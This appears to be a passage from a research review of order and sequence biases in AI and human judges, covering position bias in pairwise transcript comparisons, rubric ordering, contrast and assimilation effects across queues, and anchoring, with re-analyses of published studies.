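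The judges' reasoning changed along with their verdicts. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that one transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but called the same transcript "a genuine research implementation" when it came second.

Every win for a test transcript is a mistake, because the other transcript is from real use. Averaged over both orders, Sonnet 4.5 made this mistake in 28% to 45% of comparisons and Opus 4.5 in 4.4% to 7%. Opus 4.5's low error rate left little room for a large gap in percentage points between the two orders. The judges look more alike when the effect is measured in odds. The reported ranges imply that placing a test transcript second rather than first at least tripled its odds of winning with either judge. Order may have changed Opus 4.5's choices less often mainly because it could tell the transcripts apart more easily, rather than because it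 had a weaker preference for the second slot.

Part of the effect could come from the answer format. The prompt asked judges to rank the two transcripts from least to most realistic, so a judge that repeated the order in which it had read them would name the second as more realistic. Asking for the opposite ranking would test this. The sample is also small, since each judge's 600 comparisons all reuse the same 20 transcripts and both judges come from one company.

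Menon also had the judges rate each transcript alone, from 0 to 10, three times. No test transcript had a higher average rating than any real one, so these ratings would predict a win rate of 0% for the test transcripts. The same judges did worse when they compared two transcripts side by side, even after Menon balanced the order. Averaging three ratings gives single-item scoring an advantage by removing some noise, but that is unlikely to explain error rates as high as Sonnet 4.5's. The usual argument that comparing is easier than scoring didn't hold for these two models on this task.

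### Which slot wins with shorter texts

Researchers often describe model judges as favouring the first slot. The best support comes from *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), in which twelve judges compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with "tie" as a third option. On average, the judges picked the first slot in both orders 15.0% of the time and the second slot in both orders 4.2%.

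That average depends heavily on the weaker judges. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, picked the first slot twice in 45.7% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 2.2% of cases and picked the second slot twice in 1.1%. GPT-5 leaned toward the second slot, picking it twice in 6.1% of cases and the first slot twice in 1.0%.

Other studies found no general preference for the first slot. Of the 15 judges that Shi and colleagues tested on a set of general questions, 11 leaned towards the second slot, though several only barely. The direction also changed with the task. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both almost balanced on the general questions, but on software development tasks GPT-4 leaned towards the first slot and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned clearly towards the second.

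*LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, by James Padolsey, reports tests by the Collective Intelligence Project in which eight models chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Small changes to the wording or labels, such as using "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Response A" and "Response B", could change that rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. Some of the apparent preference for the second position may therefore be a preference for a label.

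Yagubyan found the opposite preference in GPT-4o-mini, which chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. That result is hard to rely on because it is unclear whether the paper's letter A stands for a position or for one model's answers. GPT-4.1-mini chose the first answer on 17 of 29, which could easily be chance.

The layout of the prompt explains some of these contradictions. Zarei and colleagues required four judges to pick the better of two summaries for each of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and put the article either before or after the summaries. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge chose the same slot in both orders.

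| Judge | Article before: first slot | Article before: second slot | Article after: first slot | Article after: second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, though GPT-OSS-120b did so only very slightly when the article came last. Three of the four judges changed which summary position they favoured when the article moved. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an extreme preference for the first summary when the article came first and a clear preference for the second when it came last, so a researcher who tried only one layout could mistake this for a general primacy or recency bias.

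If this carries over to the shop, putting the refund policy above two support transcripts would favor the first transcript, and putting it below them would favor the second. Menon's prompt had no such reference text. It gave the instructions and then the two transcripts, and the second slot had the advantage even though the first was next to the instructions. Being next to other material in the prompt therefore doesn't always help.

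DeepSeek-V3.1 also leaned towards the second option in *PerSo* (2026), where 15 models chose between two persuaders shown in random order. It and two other models picked the second option 60% to 65.5% of the time. The other 12 were close to balanced, picking the first option 45% to 58% of the time.

### How often the winner changes

In the summary study, the two directions add up to flip rates between 24% and 53%, depending on the judge and the layout. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured flip rates on pairs of longer texts, either creative writing averaging about 3,500 tokens or clinical reviews averaging about 4,800. The judges had no rubric or reference answer.

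| Judge | Flip rate, creative writing | Flip rate, clinical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |

A judge that chose at random would change its winner on about half of the pairs. The two highest rates for creative writing are well above half, so those judges must have been choosing by position much of the time. The lower rates could include random variation.

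A low flip rate doesn't make a judge accurate. Kimi-K2.6 had the lowest flip rate on creative writing, but it agreed with the human preference only 56% of the time. When a judge flips on a pair, it matches the human preference in one of the two orders, so its accuracy on those pairs is 50%. On the pairs where order made no difference, Kimi-K2.6 therefore agreed with people only about 57% of the time.

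Flip rates can also vary widely within one data set. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined 27 runs in which models chose between texts such as film summaries and product descriptions. The models chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run. In the median run, order decided 40% of the items. GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run of a comparison and 49% of the time in another run of the same comparison that day. If an operator measures a judge's lean once and corrects for it later, the lean may have changed in the meantime.

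Consistency usually falls when judges compare more than two candidates. Shi and colleagues also gave four judges lists of three. GPT-4o's consistency dropped from 76% on pairs to 68% on lists, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 70% to 34%. Some drop is inevitable, because a judge must pick the same candidate in all three rotations of a list to count as consistent. A judge choosing at random would do so on only one list in nine, compared with half of all pairs. By that standard, GPT-4o did rather well on the longer lists.

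### What makes order matter more

Order matters less when one text is clearly better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had GPT-4 judge three pairs of models and found that position bias could almost disappear when the two models performed very differently. The same pattern in Shi and colleagues' results comes partly from how they measured the quality gap. They calculated it from the judges' own win rates and counted every inconsistent verdict as a tie. A judge that is inconsistent on 60% of pairs then can't give any model a win rate above 70%, however good that model's answers are. Inconsistent judging therefore shrinks the measured gap, so quality probably affects position bias less than their curves suggest.

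Menon's results also show that order can change verdicts even when the transcripts' separate scores are far apart. The single-item ratings separated every test transcript from every real one, yet order still changed Sonnet 4.5's win rates by at least 30 points. Order affects a verdict less when the judge perceives a large difference while comparing the transcripts, and that perceived difference can be much smaller than the difference in separate scores.

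How good the options are overall may affect which slot benefits. Yin and colleagues had three models compare résumés and paint colours, always within the same quality level. All three favoured the first option among the best and a later one among the worst, but they switched at different levels. With résumés, for example, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first candidate only in the top level, while Llama 3 8B did so in the top two. If this held for transcripts, the second slot would tend to win when both agents were weak, and the first when both were strong. However, the three models are small and old by current standards, and the experiment didn't test how they judge AI output.

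With lists of three colours at temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour at one quality level, while Llama 3 8B split its choices evenly between the first and last colours at a different quality level. A test that compares only the first and last positions would miss a preference for the middle.

Stronger judges are often steadier, as PRIMEAPE suggests, but GPT-5.2 changed its winner on about half of the long-form pairs, far more often than the much smaller Qwen3-32B. More reasoning doesn't always help either. Qwen3-32B changed its winner more often on both kinds of text with its thinking mode on than with it off. The size of the bias also depends on the question. Mikhailov and colleagues found that the same judges favoured the first answer most when comparing the relevance of two answers, and least when comparing how natural they sounded.

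GPT-5-mini and some other judges became less consistent when Zarei and colleagues allowed ties. With the simple comparison prompt, strict reversals fell in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, but total disagreement rose in six. The "equal" option can affect even a judge that rarely uses it. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs, but its disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. The researchers got better results by combining the option with a written analysis of each criterion, which changes more than the available answers.

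PRIMEAPE found the same mix of inconsistencies. Its judges changed about 35% of their verdicts when the order was swapped. In just over half of those cases they chose the same position both times, and in the rest they called a tie in only one of the two orders.

It isn't clear whether longer texts make position bias worse. Shi and colleagues found very little relationship between position bias and the length of the question, the answers or the whole prompt, but they studied ordinary chat answers and short software documents, not agent runs. Flip rates for long-form writing cover a wider range than those for news summaries, but that comparison mixes different judges, tasks and prompts, so it is weak evidence about the effect of length. Chen and colleagues sorted their texts by length, but they examined accuracy, which fell with length on some tasks and not on others.

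Order may affect verdicts more when transcripts are long. If a judge loses track of details in long transcripts, it will see a smaller gap in quality between them, so the same bias towards one position will reverse more verdicts. To test this, researchers could take pairs of short transcripts, add the same harmless turns to both, and swap the order at each length. None of the studies described here did this.

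### People choosing between two outputs

Much less evidence exists about people, and the figures are hard to interpret. The human annotators in PRIMEAPE preferred response A in 58% to 64% of the comparisons where they picked a winner, on every criterion except safety. If the responses were labelled A and B at random, that would be a substantial preference for the first position. It could also reflect quality, if the better models' answers were more often labelled A. Each pair had only one annotator, so no second group saw the responses in reverse order.

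The annotations in *PerSo* have a similar problem. The right answer was in the second position for most of the items the annotators saw, so an annotator with no preference for either position would still have chosen the second option more often.

A study of AI debates comes closer to testing order, although its participants judged two sides of an argument rather than two separate transcripts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate about a detective story, in which two AI debaters took turns accusing different suspects, and then decided who was guilty. They were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. If equal numbers of people saw each arrangement, the first speaker won about 61% of the votes.

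The second speaker always had the last word in these debates, so a recency effect would have produced the opposite result. But the study used only four stories, and each had a fixed speaking order. The debater accusing the real culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. If the two stories where that debater spoke first were easier, the 22-point difference would appear without any effect of order. Ruling this out would require running each debate in both orders, and adding participants would not help.

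This makes the debate study the best evidence here on how people judge pairs, but it is weak evidence that they prefer the first slot. It can't show whether people are more or less biased than model judges. The shop reviewer's task also differs from the participants' because she would be comparing two long records side by side and could go back to the first after reading the second.

Better evidence could be easy to collect. Some public sites let visitors compare two anonymous AI answers and vote for the better one. If such a site assigns the answers to the left and right at random and records the assignment, neither side has a quality advantage on average, so the left side should win about half of the decided votes if order has no effect. With 10,000 independent votes, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. The same calculation would work for preference annotators' choices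 if more data sets recorded which response they saw first.

### Order inside the rubric

Scoring one transcript at a time removes the first and second slots of a pairwise comparison, but the judge still chooses from a list if the rubric defines each score. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) treated this as a multiple-choice question and tested whether a score's position in the list affects how often the judge picks it.

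Six open-weight models rated short texts on a five-point rubric. For each text, the scores were listed in ten different orders: the five rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the five rotations of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Each score therefore appeared twice in every position. A judge that paid attention only to the score descriptions would pick each position 20% of the time overall, no matter how good the texts were.

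Some judges chose each position close to 20% of the time, but others strongly favored the first or last. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last score listed 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B chose the two about equally often. With Gemma-3-27B as the judge, listing the scores from 1 to 5 should raise ratings, and reversing the order should lower them.

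For most of the judges, the bias was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two or nine, so shortening the scale doesn't solve the problem. With two options, Gemma-3-27B's average bias corresponds to choosing one position about 59% of the time. A team that asks its judge for a pass or fail could therefore get a different pass rate by swapping the order in which the two options are defined.

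The effect on rankings is less clear. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate answers to each prompt, once using the standard order of scores and once using the average over all ten orders. The top candidate differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts, which they attribute to order. But some of these changes may be broken ties, because a judge that gives whole-number scores will often give two candidates the same score, and averaging over ten orders can separate them. GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias, still changed its top candidate on 21% to 38% of prompts, so a consistent preference for one position can't be the main cause for that judge. Comparing two single orders, with ties counted separately, would show the effect of order more clearly.

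The order of the criteria can also affect scores. Xu and colleagues found that when a prompt asks for several scores at once, such as coherence, relevance and fluency, a criterion's average score depended on its place in the list in 58 of 60 combinations of judge, data set and criterion. The typical gap between a criterion's best and worst positions was 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the texts. The largest gap was 0.80 points, when Qwen3.5-9B rated news summaries. If the pass mark is 4 out of 5, a shift of that size is enough to make a sound transcript fail.

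Padolsey reports a smaller effect in the same kind of test, where the average clarity score was about 3.5% lower when clarity came last. The presence of other criteria could matter more than their order. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion, but 4 when it scored several criteria together. A judge scoring several criteria together writes its scores one after another, so when it reaches the last criterion, its earlier scores are part of the text it is continuing.

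## How one verdict affects the next: contrast and assimilation

The same thing can happen across a queue of transcripts. When the shop reviewer reaches transcript 23, both transcript 22 and the score she gave it could push her next verdict away (contrast) or pull it closer (assimilation). If a model judge works through the queue in one session, the earlier transcripts and verdicts in its prompt could have the same effects.

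### The previous transcript and the previous score

Suppose five transcripts in a row deserve 5, 9, 5, 1 and 5 out of 10. The table shows how each effect might change the scores.

| Transcript | Deserved score | Score with contrast | Score with assimilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 22 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 23 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

With contrast, transcript 23 loses a point because transcript 22 was excellent, and transcript 25 gains one because transcript 24 was poor. With assimilation, transcript 23 would gain a point and transcript 25 would lose one.

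We can't tell from these scores whether the reviewer is reacting to the previous transcript or to the score she gave it, because number 22 was excellent and also got a 9. Suppose instead that the shop caps the score at 5 whenever the agent forgets to give a ticket number, and that the agent in number 22 forgot. The reviewer then reads an otherwise excellent chat and gives it a 5. If the transcript causes the contrast, number 23 still drops to 4. If the score causes the assimilation, number 23 stays at 5, because a previous score of 5 doesn't pull it up.

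With enough scores, a regression can estimate both influences:

score = c + a × merit + p × previous score + q × previous merit.

Merit has to be measured separately, for example by averaging ratings from a different group of people. A positive p means assimilation to the previous score, and a negative q means contrast with the previous item.

*Sequential biases on subjective judgments* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2018) used this method on 25 students who rated the attractiveness of 80 faces, twice each, from 1 to 8. On average, p was 0.21 and q was −0.23. A face's rating was therefore 0.21 points higher for each extra point the student had given the previous face, and 0.23 points lower for each extra point of the previous face's attractiveness. The pattern was similar for ringtones.

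The two influences almost cancel, so following an attractive face made almost no difference to a rating overall. A face with one more point of merit got a rating about 1.09 points higher. That higher rating raised the next one by 0.21 × 1.09 = 0.23 points, as much as the face's merit lowered it. The next rating did shift when the student had rated the previous face above or below its merit.

If a rater's standard changed slowly, the result would be the same even if no rating influenced the next. Someone who is generous for ten minutes and then strict will overrate several faces in a row and then underrate several. In the regression, this drift alone makes p positive and q equal to −a × p, which here is −0.23.

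A better design has people alternate between two questions. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment by Pegors and colleagues (2015) in which participants rated the darkness of one person's hair, then the attractiveness of the next person's face. A higher rating for hair darkness raised the next attractiveness rating. A more attractive face lowered it, even though participants had just rated that person's hair and not their attractiveness. A drifting standard of beauty explains neither result, though a run of choosing high numbers could explain the first. This experiment therefore supports the contrast effect better than the face ratings alone do.

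### Essay raters and diving judges

In *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017) studied real exam marking, which is closer to the shop reviewer's job. Over five days, 88 trained raters in China gave 146,727 scores to 67,500 short English essays, using a 20-point scale. A computer distributed the essays at random, so any run of good essays was due to chance. At least two raters marked each essay, and the analysis allowed for the student's marks on other parts of the test.

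The researchers counted how many of a rater's previous nine scores were high, meaning 16 or more. The next essay scored 1.8 points higher when all nine were high than when none were, which is assimilation. Nine high scores in a row were very rare. In a more realistic comparison, the next essay scored about 0.6 points (0.13 standard deviations) higher after four high scores than after one.

The estimated effect of nine high scores varied by rater from almost nothing to 4.5 points, and for seven of the 88 raters the data were compatible with no effect. The effect was weaker among experienced raters and stronger among those whose scores more often differed from a colleague's by enough that the essay needed a third rater. A supervisor might therefore look for the reviewers most affected by order among those who disagree most with others.

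However, this study has the same problem as the face ratings. A rater who is lenient all morning gives many high scores in a row, even if no score influences the next. For the exam board, the harm is similar either way, since an essay's mark depends on when someone read it. But hiding the previous scores wouldn't help if the cause is a drifting standard.

Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, reports contrast instead. The study covers 3,872 scores from eight finals at the 2012 and 2016 Games, and correlates each judge's score with the same judge's score for the previous dive. Within rounds, the correlation was between −0.19 and −0.36 in six finals and about zero in the other two. Over whole finals, it was positive in all eight, between 0.04 and 0.29. That positive correlation could arise without assimilation, because divers attempt harder dives in later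 rounds and score lower on them, so neighbouring dives have similar scores however the judges behave.

The negative correlations are weaker evidence of contrast than they seem. Only eight pairs dive in each round, so the pair that follows the best one is always weaker, and the pair that follows the worst is always stronger. Even perfect judges would therefore produce a negative correlation, averaging about −0.14 if the order is random. The observed average over the eight events is −0.21. Chance could easily account for the difference, because the order stays the same in every round. If a strong pair happens to dive just before a weak one, all 11 judges see that sequence five or six times.

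The order of transcripts in a queue can create the appearance of assimilation or contrast even when one verdict doesn't affect the next. If the queue is sorted by date and the agent improved halfway through, neighbouring transcripts will have similar scores, which looks like assimilation. If each reviewer gets a small batch with a fixed mix of good and bad transcripts, the scores will tend to alternate, which looks like contrast. An independent measure of each transcript's quality helps guard against both mistakes.

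### Runs of yes-or-no decisions

The gambler's fallacy can also push a yes-or-no decision away from the one before it. People expect short random sequences to alternate more than they do, so after several heads in a row they feel that tails is due. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015) looked for this effect in the decisions of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires.

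Chen, Moskowitz and Shue estimate that asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject a case if they had approved the one before. About 2% of decisions would have gone the other way in a different sequence. *Behavioral Scientist*, in its summary of the study, gives a figure as high as 23 points for loan officers. The researchers report that the effect was stronger after longer streaks, when incentives to be accurate were weaker, among less experienced people, and among those who didn't approve or reject nearly everything.

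The researchers can't completely rule out that the judge is contrasting each case with the previous one rather than reacting to her own last decision. Both explanations predict a rejection after an approval. But an excellent case and a barely approved one should have the same effect if she is reacting to her decision, while the excellent one should have more effect if she is contrasting the cases. Testing this requires a measure of how strong each case was, and the asylum records don't show whether any individual decision was correct.

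People may also balance their verdicts over a whole day. In *Daily Horizons*, Simonsohn and Gino (2013) analysed more than 9,000 interviews of applicants to a business school. Interviewers who had already highly recommended several applicants that day were less willing to recommend another, as if each day's applicants had to match the mix expected in the whole pool. This study's data warrant more caution than the asylum records because of allegations of data manipulation in other papers by Gino. After those allegations, co-authors of hers set up Many Co-Authors, a project that records who handled the data in their joint work, including this study.

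This kind of balancing depends on what someone expects. An asylum judge who approves about half of all cases might be surprised by four approvals in a row. The shop reviewer expects almost every transcript to pass, so 22 passes in a row shouldn't make her feel that a failure is due. She might feel that way if her manager had told her that a quarter of the transcripts were faulty.

The studies above concern essays, dives and legal cases. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) covers paid online workers who labelled short texts, which is closer to what preference annotators do. In one task, workers read about two events and said which came first. In another, they said whether one sentence followed from another. The researchers excluded workers who gave every item the same label and compared the remaining workers' labels with expert answers.

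Workers tended to switch answers in both tasks. If a worker would answer "true" 50% of the time after answering "false", the estimates imply that the worker would do so about 37% of the time after answering "true" in the event task, and 45% in the sentence task. These shifts are errors, because the estimates use the expert answers to control for any alternation in the correct answers.

When workers rated translations on a 100-point scale, the effect was in the opposite direction and much smaller. Among reliable workers, a score one standard deviation higher on the previous translation was associated with a score 0.03 standard deviations higher on the next. The effect shrank from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because workers settled on how to use the scale. Among workers who had failed the quality checks, the effect was much larger, at 0.19,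 and didn't shrink.

Even a small effect can remain after scores are averaged. Every worker on a batch saw the translations in the same order, so they all tended to make the same error on the same item. When the scores of 15 workers were averaged, translations that followed a good one still scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. A team that gives three reviewers the same queue in the same order would have this problem too.

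### What decides the direction

One theory is that a score moves towards the previous one when the two items seem similar and away from it when they seem different. In the diving study, Kramer explains that a judge who first notices what two athletes have in common looks for more similarities and gives them closer scores, while a judge who first notices a difference gives scores that are further apart. Damisch and colleagues tested the theory by telling people that two gymnasts came from the same country or from different ones. The second gymnast's scores moved towards the first's when people thought they shared a country, and away when they didn't. This is good evidence because the researchers changed the apparent similarity themselves.

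The asylum decisions don't fit the theory, which predicts that similarity between cases pulls verdicts together. Judges were more likely to decide the opposite way from the previous case when the two cases were similar. The gambler's fallacy could explain this, since a judge may feel that a different answer is due only if the cases seem to belong to the same series.

The answer format also doesn't determine whether judges contrast or assimilate. Workers switched answers on yes-or-no questions and moved towards their previous rating on a scale, but the tasks were different. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged faces as either attractive or unattractive, and their answers still moved towards the previous one.

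A better explanation for many of the conflicting results is that researchers measured different things. In early experiments, people scored the same mediocre essay higher after poor essays than after good ones, which measures the effect of the previous essays. Studies of working raters instead correlate each score with earlier scores, which also picks up assimilation to the rater's own verdicts and any drift in standards. That makes a positive correlation more likely. This doesn't explain every conflict, because Zhao and colleagues mention a study of a medical licensing exam that used a method similar to theirs and found contrast.

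They also suggest that tired, experienced raters who mark almost automatically are more prone to assimilation, because comparing each essay carefully with the last takes effort. They describe a study by Attali (2011) that found assimilation among professional raters too, though it was weaker when more time passed between essays. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each transcript might therefore show less assimilation than someone marking a 60-word essay every minute or two.

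### Models scoring a batch of passages

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, ran a version of the early essay experiments with AI models as judges. The models rated how relevant short passages were to a search query, from 0 to 3. Each batch began with passages that human assessors had rated 3 in one version and 0 in the other, and ended with passages they had rated 2. These later passages were identical in both versions, so any difference in their scores had to come from the earlier ones.

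The researchers ran 20 trials on each of ten queries, with the temperature at 0. In batches of four early and four late passages, all four models showed contrast by scoring the late passages higher when the early ones were irrelevant. GPT-4 did this on nine of the ten queries and the other three models on eight. An earlier study by Scholer and colleagues found the same tendency in people.

The effect depended on the model and the length of the batch. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B showed contrast at every batch length. Llama 2 70B showed no clear difference with four early and eight late passages, and slight assimilation with eight of each. This last result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and could be due to chance, since there were twelve combinations of model and batch length.

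All the passages were in one prompt, and the model returned all the scores together. It could have compared the late passages directly with the early ones, or reacted to the scores it had just written for them. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because relevant early passages probably scored high and irrelevant ones low. The models are also several generations old.

### Twelve models with a history of verdicts

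Temkit (2026), in *AMEL* (short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"), tested newer models on a much larger scale. Twelve models judged 63 items by answering a yes-or-no question about each: whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was a healthy choice. The items appeared either in a fresh context or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with answers. Those earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes", or evenly split. Each combination ran ten times at temperature 1, for 84,088 calls in total.

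Temkit's bias score is

bias score = share of target answers with a history − share of target answers without one.

The target is "yes" after mostly-yes histories and "no" after mostly-no or balanced ones, so a positive score after a one-sided history means the model followed it. The average score was −0.054. The paper describes this as conformity and as a shift of about five percentage points towards "no", but by its formula a negative score after a mostly-no history means fewer "no" answers.

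Converting the scores into changes in "yes" answers gives a different picture.

| History | Bias score | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

Every kind of history raised the models' rate of "yes" answers, by about nine points on average. The headline figure is lower, at five points, only because the formula counts a rise in "yes" answers as negative in two conditions and positive in the third.

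Other results in the paper support this reading. In a fresh context, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five forum comments all ten times. After ten verdicts, most of them negative, it accepted all five every time. Temkit also measured the probability that a model would begin its answer to a code question with "yes". For GPT-4.1 Nano, the probability was 0.13 in a fresh context and higher after every history tested, whether mostly "yes" or mostly "no". For Llama 3.2 3B, it was 0.14 in a fresh context and also rose after every history.

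The table also shows contrast, since the models said "yes" six points more often after a mostly-no history than after a mostly-yes one. On items that Temkit classed as borderline, a regression in the paper implies that "yes" answers rose by about 21 points after mostly-no histories, 16 after balanced ones and 4 after mostly-yes ones, which makes the gap between the two one-sided histories about 17 points.

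Temkit reports that models followed the history when it agreed with the item's correct answer and resisted it otherwise. A general shift towards "yes" would produce both results, because the correct answer was "yes" for about two-thirds of the test items (borderline items counted as "yes"). On those items, any rise in "yes" answers counts as following the history when it was mostly "yes" and as resisting it when it was mostly "no".

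### Why any history might raise approval

A judge that becomes more lenient may be correcting an overly strict start. GPT-4.1 Nano's average probability of approving code in a fresh context was only 13%, although Temkit had written a third of the code items to be clearly good and another third to be borderline. The verdicts in the histories were correct, so the model may have learned from them what counts as good enough, which could make its later verdicts more accurate than its fresh ones. The study measures how far the verdicts move and doesn't show whether they improve. The five outside annotators often disagreed about which code items were good, borderline or bad.

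In at least two small models, most of the shift comes from seeing other items judged, not from simply having a history. Temkit replaced the 50 earlier verdicts with 50 factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France, and retested the models on code. GPT-4.1 Nano's "yes" answers rose by 5 points with the factual history, compared with 30 points with a balanced history of verdicts. For Llama 3.2 3B, the rises were 18 and 45 points.

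The shift was larger on items the model was unsure about. The average bias score was −0.135 (d = −0.36) where a model's ten fresh answers were most divided, and −0.041 (d = −0.15) where all ten agreed. The smaller shift matters too, because most items were in the second group. A history can also change a confident "no" to a confident "yes", as it did with the five forum comments.

The majority answer changed in 15.3% of all combinations of model, item and history. The rate was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Some of these changes would also occur between two sets of fresh answers, but probably not many, because on average about 97% of a model's fresh answers to an item were the same.

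GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had effects about half the size of GPT-4.1 Nano's (d = −0.17 compared with −0.34). Qwen3 4B had a positive score. The paper calls it the only model that clearly moved against its history, but by the formula, it is the only one whose average clearly leaned toward conformity.

### Five earlier verdicts or fifty

The shift didn't grow with the length of the history. The correlation between length and bias score was essentially zero overall and close to zero for each kind of history. The study didn't test fewer than five earlier verdicts, so the effect may reach full size after just one. One exception was Llama 3.2 3B's probability of "yes" for code, which was 0.04 higher after 50 mostly-no verdicts than after five, and 0.13 higher after 50 mostly-yes verdicts than after five.

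Temkit also concludes that the position of one-sided verdicts in the history doesn't matter. It tested this by placing five mostly-no turns at the start, at the end, or throughout a conversation whose other 45 turns were balanced. The average bias scores for two models on code items were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38. But with 50 balanced turns, the same models averaged about −0.38 on the same items (−0.30 and −0.45). The five mostly-no turns seem to have added no bias, so moving them could hardly change the score. A fair test would use histories in which the one-sided turns affect the score.

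Unparsed answers weaken the headline result further. About 7% of the replies, such as "this depends on", couldn't be read as yes or no. Most came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, which gave such replies 28% and 22% of the time. The effect size, d, would shrink from −0.17 to −0.03 if every missing answer had gone against the reported effect, and grow to −0.32 if every one had supported it. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't tell from the study where in that range the effect lies.

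The histories in the main experiment were also written in advance, so the earlier verdicts weren't the models' own. In a smaller test, three models judged all 21 items of a domain in one conversation, from clearly good to borderline to clearly bad. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the 14th item, but the items were getting worse, so a judge with no memory should also have said "no" more often. The paper suggests the rise may be a self-reinforcing loop, though on average the verdicts barely differed from those the models gave in fresh contexts.

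### People and models on the same question

People and models both show contrast when an experimenter changes the quality of the earlier items. A mediocre essay is rated higher after poor ones, and a fairly relevant passage is rated higher after irrelevant ones. Temkit's borderline items show the same pattern once the signs are corrected. The clearest human cases of assimilation come from scores given in ordinary working conditions, where a drift in the judge's standard can look like assimilation. A model's weights don't change as it works through a queue, so it can't get tired, and any drift must come from the text in its prompt.

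The sizes of the effects on asylum judges and models are hard to compare. One earlier approval changed asylum judges' decisions by up to 3.3 percentage points. Replacing a history of 90% "no" verdicts with one of 90% "yes" verdicts changed the models' answers by 6 points on average, but it also changed most of the earlier items. Both effects were larger where the decision could go either way. Asylum judges who approved around half of their cases were more affected than those who nearly always gave the same answer, and models were more affected on items where their fresh answers were split.

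The asylum effect grew with longer streaks, while the models' shift was the same after 5 verdicts as after 50. But Temkit didn't test streaks as short as two or three decisions, so both effects could rise quickly and then level off. Reliable translation workers became less affected as they went on, but no model experiment described here reports a similar decline.

The items in these studies are all short. People looked at a face for three seconds or read an essay of about 60 words, and models judged a passage, a comment, a meal or a piece of code. Longer transcripts could reduce carry-over in people, because they leave more time between verdicts and provide more evidence about each case. For a model, 22 earlier transcripts of 20,000 tokens each would put 440,000 tokens in the prompt before the 23rd, so difficulty with long inputs could add to any carry-over or hide it.

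An experimenter can separate the effect of the previous transcripts from the effect of the previous verdicts more cleanly with a model than with a person. The experimenter can keep the earlier transcripts the same and change their recorded verdicts from "pass" to "fail". If the judge's answer on number 23 changes, the recorded verdicts must have caused the change. To measure the effect of the transcripts, the experimenter can keep the verdicts fixed and replace good transcripts with poor ones. Temkit's histories contained only correct verdicts, so the items and the verdicts always changed together.

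## Scores, labels and opinions seen before judging

An earlier verdict on the same transcript, such as a 2 out of 5 from another model or a colleague's note that something looks wrong, can also act as an anchor if the judge sees it before reading.

Tversky and Kahneman gave the classic account of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, and they usually adjust too little. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, an average increase of about 0.36 percentage points for each extra point on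 the wheel. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

### Three explanations

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. A reviewer who sees a score of 2 on a transcript starts from 2, moves up as she finds things to like, and stops too soon.

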